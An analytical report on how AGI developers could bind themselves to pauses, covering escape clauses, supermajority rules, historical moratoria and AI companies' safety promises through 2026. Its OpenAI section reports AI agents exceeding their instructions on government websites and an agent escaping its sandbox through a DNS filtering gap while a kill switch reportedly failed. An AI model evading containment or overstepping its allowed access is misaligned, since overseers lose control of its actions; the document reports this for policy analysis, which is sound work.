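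Limits built into hardware come closest to removing the option to break a commitment. A bank vault with a time lock won't open early even if a robber threatens the manager, and Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock. Engineers could design AI chips that stop working without a regular licence from an outside body, or that can't exchange data fast enough to train the largest models together. Whoever issues the licences can undo the limit, and a skilled engineer with physical access to the chip may be able to as well. The limits don't cover better algorithms or chips already in use.

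Combining commitment devices helps most when a different group of people can undo each one. If the same board can rewrite the pledge, amend the charter and settle the contract, the three together may be little stronger than one.

### The cost of being bound

A very strong commitment can also be a bad one. A measurement error in the test might trigger a halt. A pandemic might begin during a pause, when only a stronger model could design a drug in time. Or directors ten years from now may have to obey a rule that made sense only for the AI of 2026.

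In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied this problem using a person who wants to save but knows they will be tempted to spend. The person may also have a genuine need for money later that nobody else can verify. Giving up all choice would prevent overspending but leave nothing extra for a real need. They found that the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings, and under fairly broad conditions that minimum is the only restriction. When someone wants to spend a very large amount, no genuine need could be great enough to justify it, so allowing it would only let them give in to temptation.

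The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be. Suppose money is worth 1.5 times as much in an emergency as in normal times. If the tempted person gives the future less than two-thirds of the weight they gave it when planning, the best rule allows no choice.

For a developer, the equivalent rule would be an upper limit on capability, with complete freedom to be more cautious. If the temptation to continue grows as AGI gets closer, the limit should leave the least freedom at the end. Amador and colleagues also note that the conflict between commitment and flexibility disappears if an outsider can verify the need, because the plan can then specify what to do in each case. Good independent testing would let a developer make a strict promise while giving up less flexibility, and would make breaches easier to detect.

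A rough calculation shows when an unbreakable promise is worth having. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an emergency in which a developer loses 100 points by keeping the promise. Otherwise, keeping the promise is right, but a developer who is free to break it would do so 30% of the time and lose 40 points. On average, the developer loses 0.95 × 0.3 × 40 = 11.4 points with a free choice and 0.05 × 100 = 5 points with an unbreakable promise. With these numbers, the promise is better unless the chance of an emergency is above about 11%.

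### Ways out

An escape clause lets a party suspend its obligations without leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* that using one must carry a penalty. The penalty has to be large enough to stop countries from using the clause all the time, which would leave the agreement achieving little, but small enough that a country under severe pressure uses the clause instead of quitting. Under world trade rules, a country that used the main escape clause to protect an industry had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner also think such clauses make agreements easier to reach, since nobody has to accept terms that might become unbearable.

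The fee for breaking the promise in the example would need to be more than the $20 billion the developer could gain by breaking it in normal times, but less than the developer would lose by keeping it in an emergency. Such a fee is difficult to set if the emergency mainly hurts other people. A developer won't pay $25 billion to end a pandemic unless somebody reimburses it, so a government would have to cover the fee or make the request itself.

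Escape clauses are also safer in trade agreements than in AI agreements, because a country can remove a tariff a year later, but nobody can be sure of removing an AI system that has copied itself elsewhere. An escape clause for AI should therefore allow something narrow, such as using an existing model for a stated purpose, before it allows anyone to train a stronger one.

Someone must also check that the emergency is real. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017), governments may set any tariff below an agreed cap but need verification to exceed it. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) shows that a limit with an audited escape clause is the best rule when audits are cheap enough. When audits cost more, auditing only medium-sized requests can be better, but the rule-maker must then be willing to stick to decisions that look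 wrong after the audit.

Halac and Yared give Germany's budget rules as an example. Until 2010, the government could exceed its borrowing limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could mean almost anything. The newer exception covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and seriously affect its finances. Parliament must approve its use, along with a plan to repay the extra debt. A commitment could likewise require an AGI developer to explain, before exceeding a limit, how it would return to it.

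An escape clause helps only if the auditors are accurate enough. In the calculation above, suppose they refuse 10% of genuine emergencies and approve 10% of unjustified requests. The average loss falls from 5 points to about 1.6. If they instead approve half of the unjustified requests, the average loss rises to 6.2 points, and the developer would be better off with no escape clause.

Escape clauses cover only the kinds of emergency their drafters thought of. Halac and Yared note in other work that fiscal constitutions can't prescribe a policy for every contingency. A supermajority rule can deal with surprises, because it depends only on whether enough people agree to release the developer. If there is no emergency and each member of a nine-person board has a 50% chance of giving in to temptation, a simple majority will release the developer half the time, but a rule requiring seven votes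 will do so only 9% of the time. In a real emergency that each member has a 90% chance of recognising, seven or more will vote for release about 95% of the time. These figures assume that members decide independently, which they may not do if they all own shares in the company and so face the same temptation.

Ernesto Dal Bó shows that a randomly chosen committee with the right supermajority rule can behave like Rogoff's central banker. According to *Supermajority voting rules*, such rules work by favouring the status quo, which also helps explain why constitutional changes usually need more than a simple majority. But a few members can demand favours in return for their votes. *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* compares a supermajority rule for government borrowing with a strict limit and with no limit. The supermajority rule can do better than either, but when the governing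 majority is already large, bargaining for the remaining votes can distort spending and leave the public worse off than with no rule.

A sunset date ends the commitment unless somebody renews it. It is the best protection against a rule that turns out to be a mistake, because nobody has to admit the mistake or win a vote to repeal the rule. It may also reassure people like Matthew Barnett, who fear a pause that never ends. But the date could arrive just when the developer is most tempted to break the commitment, and people who want to keep it would then have to win a vote to renew it. Rosendorff and Milner think sunset dates and planned renegotiations are usually more burdensome than escape clauses, since they reopen the whole bargain.

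A fixed end date also creates the last-round problem of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A developer whose promise ends in January can spend December preparing a training run, and rivals who expect this will prepare too. The parties could instead agree that the promise always has two years left to run unless one of them gives notice. This removes the fixed end date and gives the others two years to respond, although the party giving notice could use the same two years to prepare.

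## Earlier moratoria on science and weapons

Scientists and governments have used pledges, funding rules, laws and treaties to halt work that was dangerous, valuable or both. The results range from a seven-month pause with no known breach to a weapons treaty that one of its main negotiators secretly broke for 17 years.

### Pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some researchers worried that it might carry cancer genes out of the laboratory. The biochemist Paul Berg held off on his own experiments because he couldn't rule out a danger to his staff. In July 1974 he and several colleagues asked other scientists to hold off too, but only on the experiments the group thought most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments involving animal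 tumour viruses and those making bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this can only mean no breach came to light. The pause ended in February 1975, when most participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to resume the work under strict rules.

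The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in 1976. The riskiest experiments needed airlocks and protective clothing, and some required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The rules did not have the force of law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money. It could also amend the rules, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

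Biologists gave up very little by waiting seven months, and they knew a conference was coming. There was also hardly any industry to object. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety and commercial hopes even then, but Genentech, which commercialized the technique, was founded only in 1976.

On 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the United States paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Such research alters viruses in ways that can make them deadlier or more contagious. The pause did not apply to privately funded work. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause halted 21 projects, 10 of which later got exemptions.

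Government advisers used the pause in gain-of-function research to commission a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department published a new review process. In effect, ending it required only that a procedure be in place, not that anyone show the experiments were safe. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby said he would have liked to see the process working before the pause ended. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch noticed a loophole. Researchers had to show that no safer method could answer their question, but they could always meet that requirement by asking whether one particular strain might evolve to spread, which only the dangerous experiment can answer.

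The argument continued after the pause. A presidential order suspended this kind of research again in 2025, and in July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. A review board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work falls outside the ban, and a researcher who fails to report a dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years. According to the policy, only a statute could stop all such work in the country. In CIDRAP's report *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, microbiologists said the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

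Restraint on human germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit, rests on national laws and professional disapproval. At an international summit in 2015, scientists said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried no criminal penalty. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made the act a specific crime. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and hadn't made them public. If he had kept quiet, the public might have learned of the children much later or never.

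### Weapons

From 1953 to 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and people around the world grew afraid of the fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the other two did the same. All three then hurried through more tests before the moratorium began that autumn (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

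No treaty bound the three governments to their promises. Experts had concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons, but it was to be built under a treaty that the negotiators never finished. They disagreed over inspections. After years of bargaining, President Kennedy would consider as few as five a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A country can therefore refuse inspections because it is behind, even if it does not plan to cheat.

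The pause held back American work on compact weapons with less fallout, according to Time, and Eisenhower had to overrule the Defense Department to extend it by two months. After that, the United States promised only to give notice before testing again. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. This burst of testing is the closest historical parallel to an AI overhang. Some of it came from the crisis, but both militaries had also had nearly three years to design weapons they couldn't test.

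In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which were the easiest to detect. France and China didn't sign the treaty. Burr and Montford call the ban a public health success but a failure of arms control, because testing moved underground and became routine.

The Biological Weapons Convention had even less verification. The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. Britain then drafted a treaty that included on-site verification, but the Americans and Soviets removed that provision before the signing in 1972. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some nominally civilian, which could have begun making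 thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order.

In 1979 anthrax from a military site killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments obtained firm evidence of the banned weapons programme only when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter as many as fifteen times in just over a year, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, denied it. Russia admitted in 1992 that the banned work had continued until that March. It agreed to open its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

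### Whales and Antarctic minerals

In 1982 the member governments of the International Whaling Commission voted to cut commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. They promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider "the establishment of other catch limits" (quoted in California Coastal Commission, 2010). The whaling commission adopted a formula for safe catches in 1994, but its members never agreed on how to inspect whalers who used it. Changing the limits takes a three-quarters majority, so they are still zero. In October 2026, at a meeting in Hobart, Grenada withdrew a resolution that could have led to a return to commercial whaling (*International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026).

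A member of the International Whaling Commission that objects to one of its rules isn't bound by it. Norway objected to the moratorium and still hunts. Iceland left and rejoined with an objection, and Japan hunted under a scientific exemption before leaving in 2019, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) explains. Even so, the number of whales killed fell from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. The opt-outs probably helped the moratorium survive, because they let a few determined countries keep hunting without overturning the rule for everyone else. Iceland may now stop, because its government plans to propose a permanent ban in February, according to Reuters' *Iceland to propose whaling ban, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

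Australia and France rejected a 1988 agreement that would have allowed regulated mining in Antarctica. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty's members instead banned all mineral activity except research, and the ban took effect in 1998. Until 2048, only a unanimous vote of the countries with decision-making rights can change it. After that, any of those countries can call a review conference, but the ban stays unless binding rules on mining are in force. Members may inspect one another's stations. So far nobody has tried to mine in Antarctica.

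### The cases compared

| Halt | Who stopped, and for how long | What bound them | How anyone checked | What they gave up | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, 7 months | Professional reputation | No formal checks | A few kinds of experiment | Conference agreed on safety rules |
| Nuclear tests | US, USSR and Britain, nearly 3 years | Public statements | Each side's own instruments | New weapon designs | USSR resumed testing |
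| Biological weapons | Treaty members, since 1975 | Treaty | No inspections | A class of weapon | Still in force; USSR cheated until 1992 |
| Gain-of-function | US-funded laboratories, 3 years | Loss of funding | Grant reviews | 21 projects, 10 later exempted | New review process; ban in 2026 |
| Commercial whaling | Most whaling nations, since 1986 | Treaty, with opt-outs | Catch reports and visible ships | A shrinking industry | Still in force |
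| Antarctic mining | Treaty members, since 1998 | Treaty | Mutual inspection | Minerals nobody was mining | Still in force; review possible from 2048 |
| Germline editing | Most scientists, since 2015 | National laws and reputation | Ethics boards and colleagues | A rarely needed treatment | Still holds, after the 2018 breach |

### What the lasting halts share

The halts that have lasted best required their members to give up little. Critics of Icelandic whaling say that fewer than 1% of Icelanders regularly eat whale meat and that one billionaire covers the industry's losses, according to Brussels Signal's *Iceland resumes whale hunt after two year pause* (2026). People also had substitutes for what they gave up. Vegetable and mineral oils had replaced whale oil, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them. The United States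 could give up germ weapons more easily because it had nuclear ones.

A moratorium is also easier to maintain when violations are hard to hide. Whaling needs ships and ports, and a mine in Antarctica would need a supply line across the ice. But the Soviet Union could hide its germ weapons programme inside ordinary-looking institutes.

Having few capable actors makes an agreement easier to reach but doesn't make it last. Only three countries had to keep the test moratorium, and it still collapsed, because two of them were close to war and thought the tests had military value.

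The most important feature of a review date is what happens if the review ends in disagreement. Eisenhower's one-year offer would lapse unless he renewed it. The whaling and mining bans continue unless a large majority replaces them, and the whaling ban is still in force 36 years after its 1990 review.

### Why the famous cases mislead

These seven halts are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often moratoria succeed. People remember Asilomar because it worked and the Soviet programme because it was scandalous, while a proposed moratorium that nobody joined leaves little record.

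Some of the successes would also have happened anyway. Whaling catches had already fallen by about 90% by 1986, from nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. The 1982 vote may explain some of that fall, but whalers had also been running out of whales. The mining ban's perfect record may be due to kilometres of ice and the lack of any deposit worth mining.

Undiscovered cheating makes the record of moratoria look better than it is. If the Soviet director hadn't defected, people might have considered the Biological Weapons Convention a model of restraint for years.

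### How AI compares

Profit is the main reason a pause on AI would be harder to sustain than the earlier halts that lasted. Companies already sell the systems that a pause would stop them from improving, and they expect AGI to be worth far more. None of the lasting halts listed here required giving up nearly as much profit. Armies and intelligence agencies also want AI, and the only listed cases in which a major power broke or abandoned its commitment are the two involving weapons.

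The small number of chip suppliers is the feature of AI that most favors a pause. All the makers of the most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Governments that controlled those chips could have more leverage than the NIH had through its control of research money in 1976, because even privately funded developers would need the chips. Better algorithms would gradually weaken that leverage by reducing the number of chips developers need.

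A very large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a city, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. A treaty might therefore cover only the largest training runs, which are the easiest to find, just as the 1963 test ban treaty covered only the tests that were easiest to detect. Developers would then have a strong reason to put their effort into whatever remained legal, as the nuclear powers did when they moved their tests underground.

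Today's models would substitute for AGI in some uses, but not for a government that fears a rival will get AGI first. Developers could also use Lipsitch's loophole by defining a goal so narrowly that only a stronger model would meet it.

A review date would be the easiest feature for an AGI pause to copy. If the pause continued by default, like the whaling ban, a deadlock among its members would leave it in place, which is what people who fear a permanent pause object to. If it lapsed by default, one member could end it by refusing to renew it.

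Software is also harder to control than anything on the list. All seven halts restricted physical acts, and even the 2026 American policy on viruses does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. The United States could destroy its germ weapons and convert the factories, but a developer who deletes a model can't easily prove that no copy survives. A thief can also take a copy of a model while the owner keeps the original.

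The moratoria that lasted could survive some violations because the harm was roughly proportional to their number. Whalers killed more than a thousand whales in 2023, but the whaling moratorium still largely achieved its purpose. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment affected a few children. If the danger is a single AI system that escapes human control, one successful violation could be enough to defeat a pause, so an AI agreement observed no better than the whaling moratorium might delay a catastrophe without preventing it.

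## What AI companies have promised and what they did

Since at least 2018, AI companies have promised to stop, slow down or let outsiders check their work if certain things happen. They wrote most of these promises themselves and can usually change them without anyone else's permission. Several became hard to keep in 2026, so there is now some evidence on whether companies keep such promises.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

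In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of its principles. The company worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details for later, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

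Few companies have offered, as OpenAI has, to stop competing when a rival is close to winning. But OpenAI decides whether the rival is careful enough and how likely it is to succeed. Shane Legg's forecast of a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 might seem to meet the condition. OpenAI could answer that it meant something more demanding by AGI, or that Legg wasn't predicting that Google DeepMind would build it first.

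OpenAI shows no sign of standing aside. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory and had little to lose by making the promise. If it kept the promise now, it would be helping a competitor with money from investors who wanted OpenAI to win.

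### How Anthropic's duty to pause became an option

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the company's public promise not to build or release any model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its rivals were doing. The company's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

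The early changes were small. In a log of its revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it broke the letter of the policy a few times in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests it left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is probably right. But it responded to the late tests partly by extending the time allowed between rounds from three months to six.

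In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of threats covered by the security standard for its more dangerous models. The old standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

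By February 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold in the policy, for models that can do AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but said that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and removed the duty to pause.

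The person who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the suspicious timing may be a coincidence. Anthropic justifies the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and a company that had stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had caused the company to fall behind.

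Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic recommends that once a developer's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, the developer make a strong argument that even a leading state couldn't steal or misuse those models to cause a catastrophe. If its own models reach that point, Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, close monitoring of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and a public report reviewed by at least one independent expert. It doesn't promise to stop if it can't make the strong argument.

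In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Every company already has that freedom, so the addition gives outsiders nothing more to hold Anthropic to.

People who followed the policy disagree about how much Anthropic gave up by rewriting it. The person who led the rewrite points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. They also accept that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression that it had made a commitment it couldn't back out of. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that the old text read as an unconditional promise, so making it conditional was a massive change. The warning did make the promise weaker than it sounded, but legislators and job applicants who took Anthropic at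 its word had good reason to.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but preferred that it do so openly rather than break a promise later. In GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, governance researchers also reacted rather negatively at first, but they note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

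### Promises that depend on rivals

Other companies have also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its use of the framework might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar measures.

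Each company has a reasonable argument for such a clause. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, strict controls on another's prevent less harm. But together, the clauses let the least careful developer lower everybody's standards. Suppose three companies each promise to stay slightly safer than their least safe rival. If a fourth removes most of its safeguards, the other three can remove nearly as many without breaking their promises.

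Anthropic's current policy also includes commitments to do more if other developers do. The company says it aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. GovAI adds that Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at a similar cost. Conditional commitments like these could help rivals get out of a race. But they don't help if every company waits for another to go first, and Anthropic still decides when it is confident enough that others are following the recommendations.

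### Four executives agree to slow down

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of rival companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing at ten in the morning. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

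In these short endorsements, Musk, Altman and Hassabis named no speed, date or penalty. If a company later trained its next model as fast as it could, nobody could prove that it had broken its word.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (rules that favoured the companies) or else an election stunt. His challenge is a good test of whether a company will make sacrifices for what it says it wants. But a refusal would be weak evidence against a general slowdown, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Amodei had already argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed.

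Altman said that OpenAI didn't need a new law or an exemption from competition rules before it addressed safety, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports, so OpenAI can't use the lack of either as an excuse for waiting. He also said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That could be expensive, but OpenAI can go public later, and it could still look for private investors.

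### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI did stop some of its work two weeks later, as it had already done once that summer. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI systems. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this pause began in July after the attack on Hugging Face.

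*接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its newest generation of models and any use of them with outside tools. The company still launched products a few days later.

OpenAI announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online. But OpenAI's incident report links the halt to a separate event on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

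On that day, an agent was doing a search task in a sandbox. After failing to reach search engines directly, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff began investigating three minutes later. They needed two and a half hours to end the training run. TechSpot reported in its headline that the kill switch failed, which may explain the delay. OpenAI has since blocked the route in two independent layers of its defences.

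OpenAI considered this incident less serious than earlier ones. To its credit, it stopped work over a warning sign instead of waiting for serious damage. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again as new problems appeared. Only OpenAI can judge whether that condition for resuming has been met. There seems to be no public account of how long the halt lasted or what OpenAI lost by it, so outsiders can't tell whether it gave up days or months of progress.

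The halts also came late. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed safety warnings that people inside the company had given them months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers. If the report is accurate, the company carried on when only its own staff were worried and stopped after the incidents embarrassed it in public, which would mean that publicity mattered more than any promise.

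### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the agreement he called "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

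- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. It also ensures that they don't break into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- A committee of independent directors receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

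The signatories agreed to take these measures whether or not a law ever requires them. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that ignored it would face no penalty beyond embarrassment. It also does not limit how capable a model can be or how fast it can be developed, so a company could carry out all four checks while training its next model as fast as possible. Trump had said days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

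Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Unlike the endorsements of 12 September, the accord is at least specific enough for people to check some of it. For example, a journalist can ask each company who its outside auditor is and which directors sit on the committee.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" inside Anthropic, with desks, entry badges and company laptops. He gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example of such a group. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic made this promise without waiting for anyone else. Altman called it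 a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. By November, Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

Access to training matters because a model can do harm before its release, as the OpenAI incidents showed. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might never learn that an earlier version had escaped its sandbox.

The public will see less than the evaluators do. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but redacts some details, such as those about its training methods and the organizations it works with. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full account of a company's defences would help thieves. But if Anthropic can also decide what the evaluators publish, the evaluators may be unable to warn anyone outside the company. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve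 the reviewers the company selects, which makes it harder for managers to pick friendly ones.

The technology critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects the arrangement to fail. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He also argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them earned would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that if Anthropic's investors paid them equally well, they would have a reason to keep those investors happy. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

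These are good reasons not to treat evaluators as regulators, but evaluators may still make cheating harder. If they raised the chance of detecting a broken promise from 20% to 80%, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from five times the gain to 1.25 times. Anthropic could send the evaluators away before they found anything, but people would notice and ask why. The arrangement would work much better if someone outside the company could impose a penalty.

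### Whether slowing down serves the leader

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. By Karpf's account, the company is winning the AI race, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. It wants the government to require tests and audits that it already carries out, which would burden its competitors more. Karpf says Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, and expects him to revise the proposals if they get in Anthropic's way.

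A slowdown can help or hurt the leading company, depending on who has to slow down. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops alone for three months, its lead falls to three months. If a rule instead forces every company to work at half speed, the rival will need twelve months to reach the point where Anthropic is now, so Anthropic could gain.

Karpf's charge is therefore stronger against the rules Amodei wants for everyone than against what Anthropic does alone. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the embedded evaluators and the 14-day waiting period do place small burdens on Anthropic that its competitors don't have to accept.

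The charge doesn't explain why companies that are behind would agree. Karpf himself thinks Anthropic is beating OpenAI, yet OpenAI endorsed the slowdown and stopped some of its own training. Companies that are behind might hope new rules would hold back the leader more than them, or all the companies might prefer rules they had helped write. Berkowitz notes that many members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a mandatory pause. Companies might have expected a voluntary slowdown to restrict them less. But a rule can be good for the public even if the company proposing it would profit, so these motives are a reason to examine the proposals in detail rather than reject them outright.

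### Bending the promise or changing the company

| Promise | Condition | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a rival that is close to AGI (OpenAI, 2018) | The rival is careful and likely to succeed soon | OpenAI | OpenAI is still competing |
| Build no dangerous model without safeguards (Anthropic, 2023) | None in the main promise | Anthropic's board | Anthropic dropped the duty to pause in 2026 |
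| Slow down (four executives, September 2026) | Mostly unstated | Each company | OpenAI halted some work for an unknown time |
| Keep the newest models halted (OpenAI, September 2026) | Ends when OpenAI is confident | OpenAI | OpenAI alone decides when to resume |
| Carry out four layers of checks (six companies, September 2026) | None | The signatories | Too early to judge |
| Admit embedded evaluators (Anthropic, September 2026) | None | Anthropic | Evaluators had started by November |

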